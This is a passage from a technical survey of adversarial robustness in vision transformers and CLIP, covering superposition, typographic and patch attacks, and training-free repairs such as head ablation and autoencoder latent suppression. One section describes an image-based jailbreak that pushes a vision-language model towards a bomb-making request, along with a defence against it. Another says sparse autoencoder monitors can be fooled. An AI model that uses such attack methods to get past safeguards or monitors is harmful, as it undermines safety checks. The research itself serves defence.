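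Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and 30 levels of sparsity, and found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. They also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. Networks without it had about twice as much interference between features. But some networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

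Researchers cannot measure superposition directly in a real network, because nobody has a complete list of the network's features. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders as an indirect measure for ResNet18, a small image classifier. At the same sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately than those of versions trained without adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and said they had no other explanation.

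Activations that vary along fewer dimensions are easier to reconstruct, but Stevinson and colleagues found that squeezing activations into fewer dimensions strengthens interference. A lower reconstruction error could therefore accompany either more or less interference. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Arora et al. (2026) add that the attack formula alone does not show that superposition causes the weakness.

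Stevinson and colleagues made the most precise predictions. The best attack on their artificial task is known and follows the formula in the cat and goose example. PGD does not use this formula, yet its perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. When every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded. Attacks also transferred between networks with similar arrangements of features. They succeeded on a second network 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, and 98% of the time when strong input correlations had forced both networks into nearly the same arrangement.

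The researchers then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the classifier to control the overlap between class directions. The table shows the results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 2/255. The third column is the correlation between an attack's predicted and actual effects on classes other than the true and target classes.

| Width of the layer | Average overlap | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
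|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Overlap clearly affects which other classes an attack disturbs. Some agreement is inevitable in the narrowest layer, because a push from "truck" towards "car" can take few directions in two dimensions. But reducing the overlap to a fifth barely changed accuracy under attack. Among pictures that the model classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly afterwards even fell, from about 20% to 15%.

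Stevinson and colleagues cite the flat accuracy under attack as evidence that the weakness doesn't come from a loss of capacity. The flat accuracy is also evidence against overlap between class directions as the main cause of successful attacks on these networks. Overlap in earlier layers may still matter, because the experiment did not control it. The researchers claim only that superposition is enough to create adversarial weaknesses, not that it is necessary.

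None of this establishes the interference account for CLIP, though Stevinson and colleagues ran a preliminary test on a CLIP ViT-B/32, using SAEs that Joseph and colleagues had published. They took 10,000 pictures that CLIP classified correctly until an attack with an L∞ limit of 0.02 (about 5/255) fooled it. They then replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. At layers 2, 5 and 8, accuracy on the attacked pictures rose from zero to only 1 or 2%, so the latents preserve most of what makes the attack work. At the last layer it rose to 11%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell to 86%. They compared the number and overlap of active latents but did not identify what those latents represent.

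### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed a different explanation. They argue that images contain patterns that help predict the class but are too faint or strange for people to notice. A model trained only for accuracy learns these patterns, and an attacker can alter them without visibly changing the image.

The best-known evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" is a training experiment. A picture of a dog, for example, is perturbed until a network classifies it as a cat, and is then labelled "cat". To a person, every picture in the resulting training set has the wrong label. Yet a new network trained on this set correctly classifies unperturbed pictures. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

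Gorton and Lewis accept this result but interpret it differently. They suggest that a perturbation combines many useful features that interfere with the target, so a network trained on such perturbations still learns something about real pictures. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the two explanations differ on whether it matters how the network represents a pattern. It should not matter if brittleness belongs to the pattern itself, but if interference is the cause, the same pattern could be robust in a network that gives it its own direction and brittle in one that does not.

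Forecasts based on named features look less promising under either explanation. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the important features may have no name, because people can't see what the images that activate each one most strongly have in common. If interference is the cause, the features may have good names, but the attack uses small amounts of so many features that we learn little about it from their names.

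### Perturbations and patches inside the network

Several studies have traced how attacks spread through a network, mostly without identifying the features involved. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) compares the tokens of clean and perturbed images layer by layer. In the first three layers, 80 to 100% of the patch tokens kept a similarity of at least 0.8 to their clean versions. The disturbance then spread, earlier and more strongly in the MLP steps than in the attention steps. Switching off attention heads may therefore be less effective against perturbations than against words written in the image, because the effect of those words reaches the class token through attention heads.

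Patches may depend more on attention. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes them as drawing a vision transformer's attention away from the object. Attention to a patch does not prove that a head responds to anything a person could name, just as attention to text does not prove that a head reads it.

Gorton and Lewis counted active latents in ResNet18. In the last stage, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while a weaker attack with a single gradient step raised it only to 128. The interference account predicts a large increase, but any unusual picture might activate more latents. Random noise of the same size would have been a useful control.

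Such changes make detection possible. The detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* needed at least 128 attack-related latents to be reliable, so the signal is spread across many latents, as interference would suggest. Detection also depends on the layer. When latents were chosen on one attack and tested on a newer one, a detector between the image encoder and the language model caught 35% of attacked pictures in one dataset, while a detector in the encoder's first layer caught 91%. The first layer mostly represents edges and textures, so its latents probably respond to the fine texture of the noise rather than to a concept.

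A simpler detector, which compared the model's raw activations with the averages for clean and attacked pictures, did as well as the SAE detector on new attacks when both combined three layers. The SAE detector did better on new kinds of pictures, such as medical scans after training on photographs, where 93% of its alarms were correct, compared with 71% for the simpler detector. The researchers did not test an adaptive attack, in which PGD would also keep the selected latents from activating.

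*Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. An SAE trained only on activations from normal operation contained latents that switched on and off with an optimised patch. The researchers subtracted part of one such latent whenever a linear probe detected the patch. When the patch appeared ten times per attempt, the success rate of the model π0.5 on simulated tasks rose from 26.0% to 32.4%. When it appeared three times, the rate rose from 46.8% to 49.2%, which is within the sampling error of 500 attempts.

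Constantly suppressing the latent cut the success rate from 54.4% to 35.2% when there was no attack, so the latent evidently also carries something the robot needs. Horiba and colleagues don't say what that is. They chose the latent after seeing the patch, and it lies in the language-model part of π0.5, not in the image encoder. Their result supports using latents as alarms, but it doesn't show a described feature predicting a patch.

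### SAE descriptions under attack

Latents are named from their responses to ordinary inputs, so an attacker may be able to activate a latent without its named subject, or suppress it while the subject is present. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests this in language models. Small changes to the input text could alter which concepts the SAE detected, and the researchers concluded that current SAEs are not robust enough to monitor these models.

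There seems to be no comparable test for image encoders. The problem could be worse there, since an attacker can adjust pixels smoothly with gradients but has to change text one word or character at a time. The ResNet18 result supports this concern, because if an attack nearly triples the number of active latents, many of them are probably responding to something other than what their descriptions name. A direct test would use PGD to activate a "water" latent in a picture without water while keeping the image vector almost unchanged, and count how often this succeeds.

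### Which attacks features can forecast

The successful forecasts so far have involved content that a person can recognise, such as a written word, the traffic light pasted next to a bee, or a reddish background in a skin photograph. An optimised patch can also be recognisable if its maker forces it to look natural, as with the patches that suggested the traffic light.

Nobody appears to have published a forecast for unrestricted patches or small perturbations based on a named feature of an image encoder. Even a well-described latent may be of little use for such a forecast. Joseph and colleagues found that only 10 to 15% of the latents in CLIP's deeper layers can steer the model's output, so many latents could respond to a patch without affecting that output.

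A fair test would begin by listing the latents that push towards a target class, before anyone optimises a patch for that class. If the finished patches activate those latents more than equally influential ones chosen at random, the list has predicted how the attack works. Predicting what the patch looks like is harder, and the buildings that CLIP labels as cheese suggest that people would often get it wrong. The overlaps between features may predict attacks better than the features' names do, since the best predictions so far, for Stevinson and colleagues' artificial networks, used only the features' directions.

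## Switching off text-reading heads and latents

An engineer who knows which heads and latents carry information about written words can try to repair the encoder by switching them off, without retraining it. The main difficulty is deciding how many to switch off. A head that carries information about words may also carry information about objects, so each additional head switched off can reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures.

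### Removing heads one at a time

Hufe and colleagues call their repair Dyslexify. They rank all heads by the share of attention that each gives to text, then work down the list:

1. Remove the next head, along with any heads removed so far.
2. Measure accuracy on ImageNet-100 pictures with and without added text.
3. If accuracy on the pictures with text has not risen, restore the head and go on to the next one. Stop after ten such heads in a row.
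4. If clean accuracy is at least one percentage point below that of the intact model, restore the head and stop.
5. Otherwise, leave the head off and continue.

Suppose a model's accuracy is 75.0% on clean pictures and 47.0% on pictures with text. Switching off the first head changes these to 75.1% and 51.0%, so the search leaves it off. Switching off the second head as well lowers accuracy with text to 50.5%, so the search turns it back on. Switching off the third gives 74.6% and 56.0%, so it stays off. Switching off the fourth raises accuracy with text to 58.0% but lowers clean accuracy to 73.8%, 1.2 points below the start, so the search turns it back on. The search ends with the first and third heads off.

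The search used the training pictures of ImageNet-100. The table gives the results on other pictures, with changes in percentage points.

| Model | Heads removed | ImageNet-100 with text | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9% → 66.8% | +12.0 | +31.1 | +14.5 | +0.6 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9% → 72.2% | +16.6 | +10.0 | +14.5 | −0.2 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1% → 75.3% | +15.2 | +26.7 | +21.8 | −0.3 |
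| ViT-g | 29 | 46.7% → 68.8% | +12.0 | +9.4 | +16.4 | −0.7 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9% → 78.6% | +11.9 | +20.0 | +21.8 | −0.3 |

Accuracy on ImageNet-100 images with text rose by 17 to 22 points, and clean accuracy on the same classes fell by at most 0.7. But the one-point limit didn't hold for other kinds of pictures. ViT-L lost 1.7 points on a set of aircraft types and 1.2 on a set of dishes.

According to the published count, the removed heads make up 5.6% of all heads in ViT-B (8 of 144) and at most 10.1% in any model, the share in ViT-L. That count assumes 12 heads per layer, which is correct for ViT-B. Liu and colleagues count 16 per layer in the larger models, which would lower ViT-L's share to 7.6%.

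The search repeats the accuracy test for every candidate head, so on one GPU it took about an hour for ViT-B and almost seven hours for ViT-H. Hufe and colleagues report that the search finds nearly the same heads with a much smaller random set of pictures.

A greedy search like this can miss heads that carry the same word, since removing just one of them may not change the answer. The search restores the first head before it tries the second, so it keeps both. It also stops at the first helpful head whose removal lowers clean accuracy too much, even if removing helpful heads later in the list would lower it less.

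### Misleading labels on skin pictures

Hufe and colleagues also applied Dyslexify to WhyLesion-CLIP, the version of CLIP for skin lesions. A misleading word on a picture of a malignant lesion can make the model classify the lesion as benign. The researchers chose which heads to switch off using ISIC2019, where the task is to tell benign from malignant lesions, and then compared the original and repaired models on four datasets.

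| Test set | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with text | Loss caused by text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 84.1% → 84.4% | 62.1% → 81.4% | 22.0 → 3.0 |
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% → 77.5% | 55.2% → 70.9% | 22.6 → 6.6 |
| BCN20k | 32.0% → 32.5% | 19.7% → 26.5% | 12.3 → 6.0 |
| HAM10k | 35.7% → 40.2% | 19.5% → 24.4% | 16.2 → 15.8 |

On the melanoma set, the repair removes most of the damage from the added text. On HAM10k, accuracy rises by 4.9 points on images with added text, but it also rises by 4.5 points on clean images, so the text does almost as much harm as before.

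This difference may arise because Hufe and colleagues chose the heads on a task with two answers, while BCN20k and HAM10k have seven or eight possible diagnoses, with longer names such as "melanocytic nevi". Other heads may carry these names, and choosing the heads again on HAM10k would test this. The pictures probably don't explain the difference, since ISIC2019 draws most of its pictures from those two sets.

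### Redirecting a head's attention

Dyslexify sets a head's contribution to the class token to zero. Attention reweighting instead changes where the head takes its information from. It fixes the class token's attention to itself at a value α and shrinks or stretches the attention to the patches so that everything still adds up to one:

new A(class token) = α

new A(patch j) = (1 − α) × A(patch j) ÷ (sum of A over all patches)

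This example reuses the invented head that gives most of its attention to a text patch. The columns for writing and fur show how much of each a token supplies.

| | Writing | Fur | Original attention | α = 0.4 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Patch with text | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Patch with cat | 0 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Head's output: writing** | | | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
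| **Head's output: fur** | | | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

With α = 1, the head copies only from the class token, so it no longer carries information about the word to the class token. It also stops carrying information about the fur, which is why reweighting can reduce accuracy.

In a real head, the class token's own vector is usually not zero, so the head still adds something to the sum. This may disturb later layers less than ablation does. When a picture contains no text, the top text-reading head in ViT-B already gives much of its attention to the class token, and α = 1 puts it in roughly that state for every picture.

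Hufe and colleagues used reweighting to test whether the selected heads cause the errors. They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on ImageNet-100 pictures with text. As α rose, the model gave less probability to the written word and more to the object. (A figure caption in their paper gives the opposite direction, which contradicts both their formula and their main text.)

This dose-response curve is stronger causal evidence than a correlation between attention and errors would be. Large, clear lettering might attract a head's attention and also fool the model in some other way, which would produce a correlation even if the head didn't contribute to the errors. In this experiment, only α changes and the pictures stay the same, so differences in lettering can't explain the trend.

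Raising α above its usual value weakened the attack, and lowering α strengthened it. This also makes general damage an unlikely explanation, because if any interference with these heads weakened the attack, changes in both directions should weaken it. Liu and colleagues found the same steady trend when they averaged results from five CLIP models at five values of α, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Neither group ran the sweep on randomly chosen heads, so it is unclear how much of the trend is specific to the selected ones.

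### Thresholds instead of a search

*Dyslexify* needs labelled pictures and many rounds of testing. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, published in July 2026, replaces this search with a threshold on each head's Text Attribution Score. It applies reweighting with α = 1 to every head that scores far enough above the average for its layer, so it can switch off both heads when two carry the same word.

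The table shows the effect of the threshold for ViT-H/14. The middle columns are for RTA-100.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Heads muted | Chooses the object | Chooses the written word | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | 53.4% | 42.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 66.5% | 27.1% | 83.9% |
| 1 | 15 | 76.3% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 75.9% | 14.0% | 83.2% |

Switching off four heads achieves more than half of the possible gain without reducing clean accuracy. The result is also similar for 15 and 24 heads, so the threshold doesn't have to be exact.

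The random directions used to compute the score affect some results. For ViT-bigG/14, the paper's main result on PAINT is a rise from 49.5% to 79.6%, but the repaired model averaged 75.0% over four random seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. ViT-B/16 gave the same results with every seed.

### Muting a head only when it is unusually active

Always muting the same heads affects pictures without any text as well. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced a gate that makes the decision separately for each picture. Let φ be the length of the vector that a head adds to the class token, and let μ and σ be the average and standard deviation of φ on clean pictures. The gate mutes the head only if

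(φ − μ) / σ > θ

Suppose a head has μ = 2.0 and σ = 0.5, and θ is 1. A plain photograph of a cat gives φ = 2.2, which is 0.4 standard deviations above average, so the head works as usual. The same photograph with "goose" written on it gives φ = 3.1, which is 2.2 standard deviations above average, so the gate mutes the head. The gate uses quantities the model already computes, so it adds very little computation.

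The table below gives accuracy changes in percentage points for heads that Liu and colleagues chose with the Clarity Score. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, which they obtained by resampling the test pictures.

| Test set | ViT-H/14, always muted | ViT-H/14, gated | ViT-bigG/14, always muted | ViT-bigG/14, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | +21.8 [19.0, 24.6] | +18.3 [15.7, 20.9] | +13.8 [11.2, 16.5] | +9.6 [7.4, 11.7] |
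| Disentangling | +46.9 [39.4, 54.4] | +38.1 [30.6, 45.6] | +40.6 [33.1, 48.1] | +31.9 [25.0, 39.4] |
| PAINT | +25.5 [16.4, 34.5] | +20.9 [11.8, 30.0] | +20.9 [11.8, 30.0] | +15.5 [7.3, 23.6] |
| ImageNet-100 with text | +23.3 [22.0, 24.6] | +20.9 [19.7, 22.1] | +12.8 [11.6, 14.1] | +14.6 [13.4, 15.7] |
| Clean ImageNet-100 | −0.5 [−1.0, 0.1] | +0.1 [−0.2, 0.5] | −3.3 [−4.0, −2.6] | −0.4 [−0.7, −0.1] |

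The paper reports the ungated repair's clean loss in ViT-bigG/14 as 2.9 points in its main text but 3.3 in its detailed tables. The 2.9 figure matches a test on half of the clean pictures, and the 3.3 figure matches a test on all of them.

For ViT-H/14, the gate sacrifices 2 to 9 points of accuracy on attacked images to avoid losing about half a point on clean ones, which is worthwhile only if attacks are rare. For ViT-bigG/14, the gate avoids a much larger loss on clean images. It also improves accuracy on ImageNet-100 with text, which suggests that some of the muted heads also carry useful information about objects.

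For that model, choosing different heads helps more than gating. When the heads are chosen with the Text Attribution Score and muted on every picture, clean accuracy falls by only 0.6 points and accuracy on ImageNet-100 with text rises by 18.0 points. The gain on Disentangling, however, drops to 24.4 points.

Liu and colleagues write that clean pictures rarely trigger the gate, so by construction it causes almost no loss of clean accuracy. How often clean pictures trigger it depends on θ, which they tuned on half of their ImageNet-100 pictures with text. In four of their ten combinations of model and score, the best θ was 0.25. If φ followed a normal distribution, the gate would then mute a head on about 40% of clean pictures. Yet clean accuracy fell by no more than half a point in those four cases, so the choice of heads must explain part of why the loss was small.

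They also tried a finer repair that suppresses individual patches, using one average text direction per head to choose them. It failed to restore accuracy under attack. Different words activate different latents, and averaging them blurs the differences. The average direction was close to chance at picking out patches with text (an AUC of 0.37 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance), while individual latents reached 0.74 to 0.92.

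### Suppressing latents

Joseph and colleagues removed latents instead of heads. Their search had linked 495 of the 49,152 last-layer latents in CLIP's ViT-B/32 to writing, and they set those 495 to zero.

| Test set | Unmodified model | Latents suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 66% | 72% |
| PAINT | 63% | 67% |
| Disentangling | 54% | 79% |

ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points. The 25-point gain on Disentangling is far too large to be chance, but the four-point gain on PAINT is only about four pictures. In their experiments on misleading backgrounds and hair colour, Joseph and colleagues removed random latents as a control, which had little effect. They report no such control for written text.

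Acting at the last layer may limit this repair, because the written word "goose" has probably already activated some of the same latents as a photograph of a goose. The search was for latents that respond to added text in general, so suppressing them could leave the goose latents active. Muting a head in an earlier layer can prevent the word from activating the goose latents.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, used latents against a different attack. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the vectors of both CLIP encoders and gave each latent the score

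R = average of (activation on the image ÷ (activation on the image + activation on its caption))

A latent counts as text-dominant if its R is more than one standard deviation below the average. Such a latent responds more strongly to captions than to pictures, but it does not necessarily read writing inside pictures.

The attack was a jailbreak, which tries to make a VLM comply with a harmful request. The attacker starts with a harmless-looking picture, such as a landscape, and gives it the meaning of a phrase about making a bomb. As a defence, Yan and colleagues altered the picture until a chosen group of its latents matched those of a harmless picture with a friendly message. They did not switch off anything in the model.

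The jailbreak succeeded 80% of the time without the defence. The rate fell to 25% when the defence matched text-dominant latents, 30% for latents that respond to both images and captions, and 50% for image-dominant ones. Matching the same number of random latents reduced it to 65%. This ranking makes sense because the attack's harmful content is a phrase. But every published rate is a multiple of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 attempts, and the gap between 25% and 30% could be a single attempt. The study doesn't report whether suppressing these latents would stop a misleading label on an object from working.

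### How a failed repair shows

Muting too many heads eventually lowers clean accuracy, as in ViT-bigG/14, but the model's wrong answers can reveal the problem earlier. When the number of muted heads in ViT-H/14 rose from 15 to 24, the model chose the written word less often on RTA-100. But answers that matched neither the word nor the object rose from 8.3% to 10.1%, and correct answers fell slightly. Muting the extra heads evidently no longer helped the model recognize the object. A rise in other errors isn't always a sign of damage, because some pictures are hard to classify even without the text.

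Repairs that use a dictionary can also introduce reconstruction error. An engineer can subtract the unwanted latents from an activation, which keeps the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, or replace the activation with a reconstruction that omits those latents, which discards that part. The second method can lower accuracy even if the engineer removes no latents, as happened when Stevinson and colleagues replaced CLIP's last-layer activations with reconstructions.

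Joseph and colleagues don't state which method they used, but they lost only 0.7 points, which suggests that they kept the remainder. In the late layers of ViT-H/14, Liu and colleagues' transcoders miss even more of the variation, between 14% and 26%. This does less harm because they use the transcoders only to choose heads, so the repaired model never receives a reconstructed activation. An inaccurate dictionary could still lead them to choose the wrong heads.

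Other parts of the model may also take over the function of the muted heads, in which case the model would keep choosing the written word. After the repair in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, ViT-L/14 still chose the word on 31.1% of the Disentangling pictures and the object on 68.3%, so almost all of its remaining errors were choices of the written word. Hufe and colleagues likewise found that their repaired models could still recognise some printed words.

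If a model still reads text after the repair, other heads may have taken over, or the search may have missed some of the heads that read text. The word could also reach the class token indirectly. These repairs change only what the selected heads send to that token, so other patches can still pick up the word and pass it on through a head that remains active. None of the studies separates these explanations. Researchers could do so by measuring how much each remaining head pushes the model towards the written word before and after the repair. This push would grow in a head that had taken over and stay about the same in one that the search had missed.

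A repair may work mainly on the kind of picture used to choose the heads. With Dyslexify, ViT-g's accuracy on ImageNet-100 pictures with text rose by 22.1 points, the most of any model. On aircraft pictures with text, its accuracy rose by only 3.5 points to 27.7%, far below its 44.1% on aircraft pictures without text.

Small test sets can hide this problem. When Liu and colleagues muted the heads with the lowest Clarity Scores in ViT-L/14, accuracy rose by 14.6 points on ImageNet-100 with text (interval 13.5 to 15.7) and by 6.4 points on PAINT (interval −2.7 to 15.5). PAINT has only 110 pictures, too few to show whether the repair failed there or worked just as well.

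## Removing features behind spurious correlations

A word written on a picture covers a few patches, and a model can usually classify the object without reading the word. Spurious cues such as backgrounds and hair colour are harder to remove, partly because they fill so much of the picture. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) finds that in all four Waterbirds groups, background patches are more similar to the text than bird patches are. In CelebA, the cue is part of the face, so it lies among the patches the model needs to answer correctly.

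Several heads may also carry the same cue. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a head in a chest X-ray model that gives 34.6% of its attention to annotations on the image in 62% of clinical pictures. Ablating this head made no measurable difference between pictures with and without annotations, and the same test on a second model also showed no difference. The paper attributes this to other heads carrying the same information, but the model may not use the annotations for its diagnosis. Ablating all the heads that attend to annotations at once would help distinguish between these explanations.

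The background is also useful. Someone who searches a photo collection for "a duck on a lake" needs the model to detect the lake, and in typical pictures the background helps identify the bird. In this invented example, positive numbers favour "waterbird" and negative numbers favour "landbird".

| Picture | From the bird | From the background | Total | Without the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
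| Waterbird on water | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Waterbird on land | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Landbird on water | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Landbird on land | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

Removing the background corrects both errors, but it also shrinks the margin on the typical pictures from 0.05 to 0.02. The model will now misclassify some unclear waterbirds on water that it used to get right because of the water. Removing too much can also create a new worst group. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) reports this on Waterbirds and CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose with the strength of the edit up to a point, then fell because a different group had become the worst.

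### Heads that encode location

The first repair of this kind for CLIP comes from an earlier paper by the researchers who later derived attacks from CLIP's neurons. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, labelled attention heads with sentences. Their algorithm, TextSpan, works on one head at a time:

1. Record the vector c that the head adds to the image vector, for many pictures.
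2. From a pool of 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT, pick the one whose text vector t makes c · t vary most from picture to picture.
3. Subtract the part that lies along t from every c and from the remaining text vectors.
4. Repeat until the head has up to 60 sentences.

They applied it to the 64 heads in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, because those layers supply nearly all of the attention heads' direct contribution to the image vector. Some heads had a clear theme. One head's top sentences described places, such as "Photo captured in the Arizona desert" and "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada". Other heads mixed unrelated subjects. The top five sentences for one included an ornate cathedral, a reptile, a seagull and a clover, so ablating a head like that would remove information about birds along with information about places.

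With 60 sentences per head, the reconstructed model kept 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.3% for the original. As with the long neuron descriptions, this result only weakly supports the labels, because 60 directions can cover most of a head's 64 dimensions whatever they mean.

Gandelsman and colleagues read the sentences and marked every head that seemed to encode a geographical location or a type of place. They replaced each marked head's direct contribution with its average over many pictures, then tested zero-shot classification on Waterbirds. The table gives accuracy before and after the replacement, in percent.

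| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
| All pictures | 76.7 → 83.8 | 73.1 → 84.2 | 77.0 → 84.1 |
| Worst group, best of 5 random sets | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |

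In ViT-B/16, accuracy rises in the two mismatched groups and falls slightly in the two typical ones, as expected from the invented example. This pattern is better evidence than the worst-group figure alone, because a general improvement in the image vector would have helped every group. The repair is incomplete, since ViT-L/14 is still 22 points less accurate for landbirds on water than on land, compared with 47 points before. One reason may be that the researchers changed only what the heads add to the final sum, so later layers could still use the background information from those heads.

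The random sets contained ten heads each. In ViT-L/14, the best of five random sets raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points, about two fifths of the gain from the chosen heads. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) uses a stricter control, ten random sets matched by layer, but only to confirm which heads carry demographic information, not to test a repair.

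### Choosing heads from the model's mistakes

Reading sentences for every head takes time and leaves room for judgement. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) instead compares correct and incorrect classifications. It uses validation pictures in which bird and background don't match and records which head contributed most to the choice between the two classes in each picture. Heads that rank first more often in misclassified pictures than in correctly classified ones count as spurious, while those with the opposite pattern count as carrying information about the bird.

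Their method, Locate-Then-Correct (LTC), sets the spurious heads to their average and strengthens the bird heads. If z is a bird head's output and u is the difference between the text vectors of two contrasting descriptions, then

new z = z + u(z · u)/(u · u)

This doubles the part of the output that lies along u. GPT-4o supplies the descriptions when asked how the two classes differ in appearance. The strengthening contributes more to the final result than the ablation does, so LTC only partly tests whether removing features works.

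Yeo and colleagues also conclude that the spurious heads carry the association between a background and a type of bird, rather than just the background itself. When they asked CLIP to name the background instead of the bird, ablating these heads reduced accuracy much less than ablating the heads that contribute most to naming backgrounds. Ablating the spurious heads also reduced accuracy only a little when CLIP had to name both together, as in "a photo of a landbird on ocean". If their conclusion is right, an engineer could remove the association and keep the model's knowledge of backgrounds. They found no such separation for gender and occupation, where the same heads carried both the gender cue and its association with the job.

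The repair hardly transfers to other animals. CounterAnimal contains photographs of animals from 45 ImageNet classes, and the backgrounds in its hard part mislead CLIP. LTC raised accuracy on the hard part by 0.2 to 1.1 points in three models when it used the heads found on Waterbirds. Ablating the heads labelled with TextSpan lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points, so heads that mislead the model about waterbirds apparently help it with other animals.

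### Suppressing latents layer by layer

Joseph and colleagues tried to remove cues with the sparse autoencoders they had trained for CLIP's ViT-B/32. On CelebA, the model had to classify the person's gender, and the misleading cue was blond hair. They selected latents as they had for written text, using a threshold τ on the difference in average activation between pictures with and without the cue. They then set the selected latents to zero in one layer at a time.

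They chose the threshold τ on validation images using two rules. Under the strict rule, they looked for the threshold that maximised both overall and worst-group accuracy. Under the looser rule, they prioritised worst-group accuracy and accepted a loss of up to 4% in the other groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test images, in percent, for the best autoencoder in each layer.

| Layer | CelebA, strict | CelebA, looser | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, looser |
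|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.4 | 81.7 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 22.4 | 30.8 |
| 2 | 79.4 | 82.8 | **24.6** | 24.6 |
| 3 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 24.1 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 23.2 | 27.7 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 22.7 | **36.6** |
| 6 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 22.4 | 33.2 |
| 7 | **81.1** | 84.4 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| 8 | **81.1** | 85.6 | 22.4 | 24.9 |
| 9 | 79.4 | **86.7** | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| 10 | 80.0 | 83.9 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
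| 11 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 22.4 | 23.8 |
| Unmodified model | 77.8 | 77.8 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Best layer, CLIP's own neurons | 78.9 | 80.6 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Best layer, random latents | 77.8 | 78.9 | 22.4 | 22.6 |

The strict gains are small in absolute terms. According to *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), CelebA's test split contains 180 blond men, and the published percentages fit a group of that size. The rise from 77.8% to 81.1% therefore means six more photographs were classified correctly. The 81.1% is also the best result from up to five autoencoders in each of 12 layers. Still, accuracy rose in every layer, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

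The random latents are a weaker control than they seem because only a small share of the 49,152 latents are active on any patch, so deleting random ones often has no effect. Random latents that are as active as the chosen ones would make a fairer comparison. Applying the same selection rule to CLIP's own neurons is a more informative control. It gained at most 2.8 points on CelebA and nothing on Waterbirds, which supports the claim that the autoencoder separates the cue better than the neurons do.

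The looser rule no longer ensures that improving accuracy for one group won't reduce it for another. In the best CelebA layer, the other groups seem to have lost little. The overall percentages fit a test of 720 photographs, with 180 in each group. The model got 14 more photographs right in total and 16 more of the blond men right, so it got two fewer right across the other three groups. But Joseph and colleagues don't publish accuracy for each group, and a small combined loss could hide a gain in one group and a larger loss in another. Whether a possible loss of 4% is acceptable depends on who is in the affected group.

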